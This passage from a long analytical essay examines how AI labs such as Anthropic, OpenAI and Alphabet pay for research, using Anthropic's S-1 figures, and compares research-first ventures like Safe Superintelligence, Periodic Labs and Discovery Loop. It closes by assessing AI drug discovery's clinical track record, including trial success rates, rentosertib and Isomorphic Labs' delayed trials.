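Still, companies often buy from their competitors. Google invests in Anthropic, rents it computers, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and competes with it through Gemini. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These arrangements last because each side can see roughly what it gains, and a contract can set out who may use which data. A pharmaceutical company could ask for the same contract terms. Anthropic's work on neglected diseases also keeps it out of the markets where its customers expect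 to make money. The conflict would become serious if Anthropic developed its own drugs for cancer or obesity.

Readers can also easily mistake a list of products and partnerships for scientific results. Claude Science has nothing like AlphaFold's blind test, which anyone could check. An enzyme system with an unknown function is a promising start, but it would count for more if an independent laboratory determined that function. By late 2026, the frontier labs' best confirmed discoveries were in mathematics and involved no laboratory work and very few customers.

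### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, an S-1, with American regulators on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion and research and development cost $9.7 billion. It describes the second figure as computing costs, but *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a smaller total for all the company's compute in the same period. The $9.7 billion therefore can't be compute alone and probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports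 that less than a third of the compute went to serving customers.

The operating loss was $693 million, which means total costs were about $17 billion.

| January to June 2026 | Amount | For each dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | 30 cents |
| Total costs | $17.0 billion | $1.04 |

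The parts add up to a cent more than the total because of rounding. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left, and after paying for everything else except research it had about 55 cents. Research cost 60 cents, so customers covered roughly 93% of it and investors covered the rest.

Even that overstates how much of the investors' cash Anthropic used. About $2.3 billion of its costs, or 14 cents per dollar of revenue, were staff pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. These reduce shareholders' stakes in the company but use no cash. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of $1.6 billion. The business generated $3.9 billion in cash over the six months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

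The position had been very different a year earlier. The table below uses figures from EconoTimes, Sacra and Nolan. I calculated compute spending for each of the first two quarters of 2026 from the half-year total and Sacra's second-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 | –$2.1 billion |
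| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | –$0.6 billion |

Investors covered nearly two thirds of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2025, but only about 3% in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company slipped back into loss that quarter mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity.

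Many headlines used a far larger number, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value with Anthropic's shares, and accountants count that increase as a cost to the company even though it pays no cash. The same cause probably explains most of the nearly $42 billion net loss in 2025, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from documents seen by Bloomberg. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that the investors record the matching gain. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

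### What the research money buys

Amodei had explained to Kantrowitz how a lab could lose money every year while each of its models made a profit. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model that earns $200 million the next year, but that year it also spends $1 billion on a second model, so it reports a loss of $800 million. The following year the second model earns $2 billion, the company spends $10 billion on a third, and the loss grows to $8 billion. He stressed that these were not Anthropic's numbers.

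In his example, research costs five times revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's actual ratio was 0.6, because its revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year while its spending on compute had grown nearly fourfold. The evidence that products can pay for research is therefore much better than when Altman and Amodei first made the case, at least for one company in one very good year.

But nearly all of this research goes into making the next Claude. Amodei said a company that stopped investing would probably still have a viable business with its existing models. Kantrowitz asked whether cheaper open models would then catch up. Amodei called that a red herring, because he cared only about which model was better at the tasks that matter. If customers care about the same thing, they will leave a lab that stops improving. So some of the 60 cents is spent on keeping the business, much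 like a drug company's spending to replace medicines whose patents are about to expire.

Anthropic hasn't said how much of its research spending goes on biology, but it could afford a lot. DeepMind lost about $1.6 billion in total from 2017 to 2019, at the exchange rates of the time, while it was building AlphaFold and much else. Anthropic spent that much on research every month in early 2026. A laboratory that lost about $650 million a year, as DeepMind did in 2019, would cost Anthropic around 1% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Money is no longer the main obstacle to a long scientific project at a company like this, but compute may be, since Anthropic was so short of it that it paid extra for short-term capacity.

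Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs tell the public how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If every lab did this and counted scientific projects separately, people would not have to guess science's share from the accounts.

### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI relied on investors much more. Its reported accounts for 2025, as presented by Cape Fear Advisors, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Investors covered about 62% of its costs, close to the share they covered at Anthropic in the first half of 2025. The net loss was $60.4 billion, again increased by non-cash charges.

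In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would be very profitable without the cost of training. For OpenAI just to break even without training in 2025, training would have had to make up at least $21 billion of its $34 billion in total spending. That is possible, since research made up 57% of Anthropic's costs in early 2026, but the reported totals aren't enough to confirm it.

OpenAI has grown quickly since. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. However, Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. If revenue and compute both triple, investors have to cover about the same share of the costs, but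 the dollar amount triples. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it can continue like this for some time. Anthropic's better position also comes from an unusual year in which its revenue grew much faster than its compute.

Google DeepMind's research has a different source of money, since Alphabet can pay for it from advertising, cloud computing and its other businesses. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, five times Anthropic's annual compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The Next Web reported that month that this construction had pushed Alphabet into negative free cash flow, meaning it was spending more than its businesses brought in. DeepMind used to depend on Alphabet's willingness to cover a loss of a few hundred million pounds, and it now shares Alphabet's money with a construction programme several hundred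 times as large as that loss.

Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, also earns money from its rival Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on hosting with Google, and Google sells Claude through its cloud. Some of what businesses pay for Claude therefore goes to Alphabet, just as some of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI once returned to Microsoft.

### What the share listing changes

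Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that its initial public offering was the largest on record, with 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Anthropic may have received less than that, because existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering and keep the proceeds. The company listed infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring and keeping staff as possible uses for the money.

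Anthropic hardly needed the new money for its current costs. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion (Sacra puts the amount raised lower, at about $125 billion). The new money matters because of what the company has promised to buy. By November it had signed agreements worth about $895 billion, mostly for compute, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months and about $447.5 billion due before 2031. Spread evenly, the $447.5 billion comes to around $105 billion a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

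Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than it has. Most can reduce their use or leave at short notice, and contracts for future work totaled $13.8 billion at the end of September. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic warned in the filing. Anthropic's own commitments will probably shape its research more than quarterly results will. If customers leave, it could use the idle chips for science, but it would no longer have the income to pay for them.

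Public investors can see the results every three months, and they react. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and by 4 December were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Forrester expected a listing to force Anthropic to choose between its long-term plans and results for investors. So far the company hasn't acted as if it felt much pressure. Within two weeks of the listing, Amodei paused the general release of new frontier models. Impatient shareholders would also gain little from closing a science programme that costs 1% of revenue, because the profit margin would barely change. A shortage of chips would be a bigger threat to the programme, and OpenAI's researchers said they had lost out on chips.

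Shareholders couldn't easily force such a change anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore spend money on neglected diseases without having to show that it will raise profits. They aren't obliged to, because the purpose mentions neither science nor medicine, and only shareholders, not patients, could sue over how the directors balance these interests.

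The voting rules give the founders more protection than the legal form does. A special share class gives Anthropic's seven co-founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of some of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would gain real control only once enough founders had left.

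Hassabis never had votes like these at Google, and the parent company could move his researchers and eventually replace him as head of the lab. Amodei can keep a biology programme going for as long as he and his co-founders want one, so its future depends heavily on what they want and on whether programmers keep buying Claude.

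## Companies and foundations set up to put research first, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic can afford to do biology research because programmers buy Claude. Several well-known researchers have left the big labs to start companies that put research ahead of products and try to do without such customers, at least at first. OpenAI's nonprofit parent instead let the company earn money and then began giving some of the proceeds to medical research.

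### Safe Superintelligence promises a single product

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, took part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. In June 2024 he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The name refers to AI that would be both safe and far more capable than people. The company announced that it had "one goal and one product" and would have "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Its business model was meant to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

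OpenAI had made a similar promise in 2015, but as a nonprofit with donors, whereas SSI was asking its shareholders to wait for a product that nobody knew how to build.

A lab with no customers can use all its chips for research. Going by Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, that would free up less than a third of its chips. The lab would also lack the revenue that covered nearly all of Anthropic's research costs, so investors would have to provide that money.

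Investors have so far been willing to fund Safe Superintelligence (SSI). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The total of $8 billion is around $160 million for each of SSI's roughly 50 employees. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the job.

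### Sutskever reconsiders

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained how his thinking had changed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and expected another age of research to follow. Labs had been improving models mainly by adding text and compute, but the supply of text is limited. He wanted a model that could learn a new task from few examples, as people do.

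This research goal makes it harder to keep the work in the laboratory, because a system that learns on the job will do some of its learning after release. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". He also said SSI might sell something earlier than planned, because superintelligence could take a long time and because there was value in people having powerful AI. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates* also quotes him as saying, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed".

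So far SSI's practice hasn't changed. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment and its newest chips, Vera Rubin, would increase SSI's compute tenfold. Sutskever said in the announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". The next month Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said that the company was about to launch its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated this and said that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. By 25 November SSI had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or announcement before the end of the year at 3%, and the chance that SSI would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 at 40%.

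SSI has therefore kept its original promise for nearly two and a half years, but outsiders have no way to tell whether its research is any good. DeepMind also relied on its owner's money, yet it published its Atari work and entered AlphaFold in a blind test. Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's research before investing, and its decision to invest is some evidence that the research is good. But Nvidia also had chips to sell, and Globes thought SSI would probably pay the $5 billion back by buying them.

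### Periodic Labs pays for its own experiments

Liam Fedus, who thinks AI's main purpose is to speed up science, started Periodic Labs in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk. Cubuk had led materials research at DeepMind, including GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals. Periodic wants to automate making and testing new materials as well as proposing them, and to train its models on the results.

Maini (2026) explains the reasoning in *Periodic Labs*. The leading language models of 2025 learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, and little unused text remains. More text wouldn't teach a model much physics or chemistry anyway. For example, to find out whether a compound superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at a given temperature, someone has to make the compound and measure it, and nobody has done this for most possible compounds.

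The published results are also misleading, because researchers rarely publish failures. Suppose ten laboratories try the same recipe for a new material, and only one succeeds and publishes a paper. A model trained on papers will learn that the recipe works. The measurements can be poor too. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Periodic's lead investor, argues that published values for formation enthalpy are so noisy that models trained on them don't predict well. Formation enthalpy is the heat a compound gives off or takes in when it forms from its elements. As an investor, the firm has a reason to present the problem as worth $300 million, but researchers in many sciences also complain about unpublished failures.

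Periodic's first laboratory uses powder synthesis, a cheap way to make many solid materials by mixing and heating powdered ingredients. The company plans for an AI system to choose the recipe, run the experiment and learn from the results, including failures. Fedus said that a single experiment can produce gigabytes of data, according to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*. But all of that data may describe one sample, and a model needs data on many different samples to predict new materials.

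At the $100,000 that Hill and Stein estimate for a protein structure, Periodic's $300 million would buy only about 3,000 experiments, a small fraction of the number of structures AlphaFold learned from. Periodic therefore has to make its experiments much cheaper, and powder synthesis is a sensible place to start. Superconductivity also gives a model a clear target, since an instrument can measure whether a sample's resistance disappears and at what temperature. That measurement doesn't show whether a factory could make the material cheaply or bend it into a wire.

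Periodic does intend to sell products. According to Maini, it first wants a model that can design a superconductor, and then plans to adapt that model for manufacturers whose researchers run their experiments by hand. These manufacturers would be customers like Pfizer in Amodei's example, but Periodic has to make the science work before it has anything to sell them.

Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic Labs' $300 million round in 2025, and Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also invested. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that OpenAI considered taking part. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Periodic was negotiating to raise hundreds of millions more. AI CERTs put the valuation at about $7 billion, though it isn't clear that the deal closed. By September the company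 had 64 employees but had not become known for any new superconductor. That is hardly a failure after one year, since DeepMind took about four years to get from starting AlphaFold to winning CASP14.

### Discovery Loop automates AI research first

Jeff Dean left Google on 5 August 2026, the day Hassabis gave up running DeepMind. He started Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all senior Google researchers or engineers. It is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic.

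The loop in the name is the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, learning from the result and proposing the next one. The company wants AI to run the whole cycle, with thousands of experiments under way at once. Dominguez (2026), in *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build*, reports that it will begin with machine-learning research, where it will be the first to use its own system. Hardware design, drug discovery, materials and clean energy come later. Dean explained that in many fields "you can fully computerize that whole loop", and AI research is an obvious example because its experiments are programs.

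Like DeepMind in 2010, Discovery Loop plans to improve AI before using it on other sciences. Software results are quick to check, so this order makes sense for the same reason that mathematics advanced before biology. But running thousands of AI experiments at once takes many chips. If Erdil and Barnett are right about how much a fixed supply of chips holds back AI researchers, compute will limit the company early.

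Dean told the New York Times, as Axios reported, that outside a public company his team might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the day's news. Dean's start-up, Discovery Loop, has no public share price, but its investors include Alphabet, the company he left. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm advising Discovery Loop, says that Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the first funding round and that Alphabet took part. Alphabet is also the start-up's long-term cloud partner and will supply its compute for at least the first year.

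Google has less control over Dean's company than it had over DeepMind, which it owned outright, or Isomorphic Labs. Alphabet is one of several investors, so it can't simply move Dean's researchers to Gemini. But Dean will need Alphabet's computers long before his company earns enough to rent computing power elsewhere.

### The OpenAI Foundation gives money away afterwards

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped its 2019 promise to give the nonprofit all profits above a cap, and gave it shares instead. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of it, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, or reducing the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation hadn't said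 how quickly it would spend the money.

The OpenAI Foundation's first grants had little to do with science. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 American community organisations in December 2025, followed by $9.5 million for groups that use AI. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give out at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum must cover life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

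Life sciences is the OpenAI Foundation's most developed programme, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. It includes work on Alzheimer's disease and creating public scientific datasets. The datasets could matter a great deal, because a company has little reason to pay for data that its competitors can also use.

In April 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research, which crypto.news compared with the Foundation's total grants of $7.6 million in 2024. The $100 million is about what OpenAI, the company, spent each day in 2025. Together with the community grants, it brings the Foundation's announced awards to about $150 million, or 0.6% of the $25 billion it promised, and those awards may not all have been paid yet. Even at $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to give the full amount.

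Research funded this way is harder to interrupt than the work of a science team inside a lab. The Alzheimer's grants came in the same month that OpenAI dispersed its OpenAI for Science group. When a rival releases a better model, executives can quickly move their own scientists to other work, but a university laboratory that already has its grant can carry on. The next grant is less secure because the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, which it has to turn into cash before spending. Those shares are worth a lot only if people keep paying for ChatGPT and the API. The Foundation also controls OpenAI, but its grants have paid for medical research elsewhere and don't determine how much of OpenAI's own compute goes to science.

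### Who supplies the chips

| | Source of money | Access to frontier models and chips | Duty to investors | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion from investors, over half from Nvidia | Develops its own models on chips from Google and Nvidia | Investors expect a return, but agreed to wait | Nothing released |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million first round, led by Andreessen Horowitz | Trains its own models; Nvidia is an investor | Investors expect a return; plans to sell to manufacturers | A materials laboratory, but no well-known discovery |
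| Discovery Loop | Venture capital firms and Alphabet | Alphabet supplies the compute | Directors must balance returns with a public purpose | None known, four months after launch |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | Controls a frontier lab, but mainly makes grants | None of its own, though OpenAI has investors | About $150 million in announced grants, two thirds for Alzheimer's |

SSI is the best test of whether a research company can stay independent once it needs a lot of compute, and so far it has done better than OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI had to run everything on Microsoft's cloud. SSI started with Google's chips, and CTech reported in 2025 that it was the largest outside customer for them. It then made its deal with Nvidia, which competes with Google in chips. Having two suppliers gives SSI some bargaining power, although a lab that has tuned its software for one kind of chip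 can't switch quickly. Sutskever also turned down Meta, and he hasn't released a product to please his investors.

But both suppliers own shares in SSI. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) lists both Alphabet and Nvidia as investors. Discovery Loop has had the same arrangement with Alphabet since it started. Periodic hasn't faced the problem on this scale, since much of its work needs furnaces and instruments. None of the three has yet shown that it can get frontier-scale compute without selling shares to a supplier.

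SSI may soon need much more money. The $8 billion it has raised since 2024 is less than the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This may not matter if Sutskever's new methods need far less compute than Anthropic's. If they don't, he will have to sell something or raise more from investors, and those with the most to offer are companies like Nvidia and Alphabet. Both earn a good deal of their money by selling chips and cloud services to labs that make products, so a slump in AI products would also make it harder for SSI to raise money for research.

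## From a predicted molecule to a medicine: what AI drug discovery has delivered

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded inside Alphabet in 2021, has raised $7.7 billion, nearly as much as Safe Superintelligence. Its stated mission is to solve all disease. People who argue that AI labs should put science first mention cures more often than any other benefit. Outsiders can also check this benefit, because drug companies have decades of records on how many drugs pass each stage of testing and how long that takes.

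### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that a drug could block or activate to change the course of a disease. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, was looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Its software analysed data from patients' tissue and picked out an enzyme called TNIK as a target.

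Next, chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target. The first one they find is rarely good enough, so they make variants until one binds tightly to the target but not to other proteins, and stays in the body long enough to work. Insilico used its models to propose molecules, which it refined into a drug called rentosertib.

The company then tests the molecule in animals, mainly to learn which doses are dangerous, and asks a regulator for permission to give it to people. Phase I trials usually involve a few dozen people and check safety and dosage. In phase II, doctors give the drug to a larger group of patients to see whether it treats the disease. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, the regulator reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

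AI helps most with finding and improving the molecule, because a program can reject thousands of candidates before a chemist makes any. It can also suggest targets, but nobody knows if a target was the right one until patients have taken the drug. A lung disease trial also has to last long enough to measure how the disease progresses, and AI can't speed up that progression.

### What happens if only the molecule gets better

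Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023 for the data company Citeline, counting each use of a drug separately. Of every 1,000 that entered phase I, about 473 went on to phase II, 132 to phase III and 73 to a regulator, and 67 won approval. The overall success rate of 6.7% is the product of the success rates at these four steps.

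Suppose AI improved only phase I, and raised its success rate to 87.5%, the best figure anyone has reported for AI-discovered drugs.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Better phase I | 87.5% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 12.4% |
| Perfect phase I | 100% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 14.1% |
| Perfect phase II only | 47.3% | 100% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 23.9% |

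The overall chance of approval nearly doubles, but seven drugs out of eight still fail. The gain also saves less money than it seems to. At the industry's usual rates, a company has to put about 15 drugs into phase I for each approval, and the higher phase I success rate cuts that to eight. But it still has to run about seven phase II trials and two phase III trials for each approval, because drugs fail in those phases as often as before. Those later trials are the expensive ones. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion and attributes most of it to trials and the failures within them, where AI has so far made almost no difference.

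These rates vary a lot by disease. Chancellor puts the overall chance at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung and other respiratory diseases. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* quotes an estimate, based on a different way of counting, of 13.8% for all drugs and vaccines but only 3.4% for cancer drugs. On either count, cancer, the disease Hassabis usually mentions, is among the hardest to start with.

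### The 24 molecules behind the optimism

The 87.5% comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, which most later reviews rely on. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished phase I, 21 succeeded, as did four of the ten that had finished phase II.

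The phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If each drug had a 65% chance of success, the top of the usual historical range, 24 drugs would do that well only about once in 75 tries. The phase II result is no evidence of improvement, since ten ordinary drugs, each with Chancellor's 28% chance, would produce four or more successes about three times in ten.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers the most natural explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease. If it doesn't, even a well-designed molecule will fail.

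But even the phase I advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, for anything from a drug whose starting molecule came from a computer program to one that AI worked on throughout, and that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

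AI companies may also have a higher phase I success rate simply because they stop fewer drugs early. In Chancellor's data, the whole industry's phase I success rate fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. It fell because companies had started enrolling patients in phase I and dropping drugs that showed little sign of working, to avoid a larger trial, not because their chemists had got worse. A start-up with one promising drug has more reason to continue than a big company with fifty. If AI companies are simply stopping fewer drugs early, those drugs will fail in phase II instead. A phase II success rate of 15% would cancel out the entire gain in the table.

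PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors, nevertheless expects AI to nearly double the success rate of experimental drugs, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The table supports a similar estimate only if the phase I advantage is real and the phase II success rate doesn't fall.

### Rentosertib and the drugs closest to approval

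Insilico's rentosertib is one of the few tests of both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that getting from the target to a refined molecule took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. The phase 2a trial that followed enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*.

Doctors randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres, according to the trial report published in Nature Medicine in 2025.

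That is encouraging, especially since patients on higher doses did better. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the margins of error for those two groups overlapped. Twelve weeks is also a short trial for a disease that people live with for years. A phase III trial would need far more patients and much longer follow-up to show that the drug slows the disease.

Other AI companies have had the setbacks common in drug development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* both discuss DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that its developers dropped after phase I even though it had looked safe. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's setbacks, reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of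 that type didn't work well. Exscientia's problem was the target, so a better molecule would not have helped.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the most advanced drug candidate with a claim to the AI label. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using machine learning and Schrödinger software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, then sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had beaten a placebo in two phase III trials and that it planned to apply for approval. This is good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but weak evidence that they can find new biology, because another company already sold a psoriasis drug aimed at the same protein, TYK2. Schrödinger's software also doesn't guarantee safety. IntuitionLabs, a firm that sells AI services to drug companies, reports that Schrödinger halted a drug of its own,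 SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis set up Isomorphic to build the tools that AlphaFold did not provide. He told Fortune that knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of finding a drug. Chemists also need to know where a molecule will attach, how tightly it will hold and what it will do there.

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. On the test cases least like anything in the training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on familiar structures. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and it can find "cryptic" pockets, places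 where a drug could attach that stay hidden when a protein is on its own. These are the company's own results, and it keeps the system to itself, so biologists have gained much less from it than they did from AlphaFold.

In 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis became Isomorphic's partners, paying $45 million and $37.5 million upfront and promising more if projects reached certain goals. Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in November MSD, another large drug company, agreed to combine its own data with Isomorphic's models in cancer research. Such data is valuable to Isomorphic because drug companies have tested huge numbers of molecules and published only some of the results.

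The company also has its own programmes, mainly in cancer and immune diseases, and plans to license those drugs to others after early trials, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2026 Hassabis said it had about 17 programmes in all and would eventually have hundreds.

Investors have paid for nearly all of this. Isomorphic raised $600 million in the spring of 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November, with Alphabet investing again in the last round. Upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis equal about 1% of that $7.7 billion.

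### When the first patient would take a drug

In 2025 Hassabis said Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. That July Colin Murdoch, then its president, said the company was hiring for human trials and "getting very close", according to The Decoder's *Isomorphic Labs prepares for its first human trials*.

*Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Hassabis moved the date for the company's clinical trials to the end of 2026 while at Davos on 20 January. He was more cautious in an interview with Fortune at the same meeting, saying that if animal tests went well, then "hopefully by the end of the year" the company would "start going towards clinical trials". Mugglehead reported that in April Max Jaderberg, the new president, told an audience in London that human studies were close but gave no date.

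According to Quartz (2026), Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that he "misspoke" when he gave the 2025 date and had meant preclinical work, which had started. That may be what he meant, but Murdoch was talking about human trials at the time, so the rest of the company seems to have expected the same thing as the public.

When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $5 billion round on 17 November, it reported "positive preclinical results" and said the money would help take its first drugs "towards clinical trials". It published no data and didn't say which drug would enter trials first or when. By early December it had not announced that anyone had taken one of its drugs.

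A delay of a year or so is common in drug development, and skipping animal tests to keep a promise would be worse than being late. Comparing Isomorphic with other drug companies is more informative. They usually need three to six years to get from a target to phase I, and Isomorphic has existed for five. It had to build its models and hire its chemists first, and some of its programmes started recently, so it may be faster on individual drugs, but outsiders can't tell yet.

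If all 17 programmes reached phase I, they would produce about one approved medicine at the industry's average success rate and about two at the 12.4% rate.

### Three years out of thirteen

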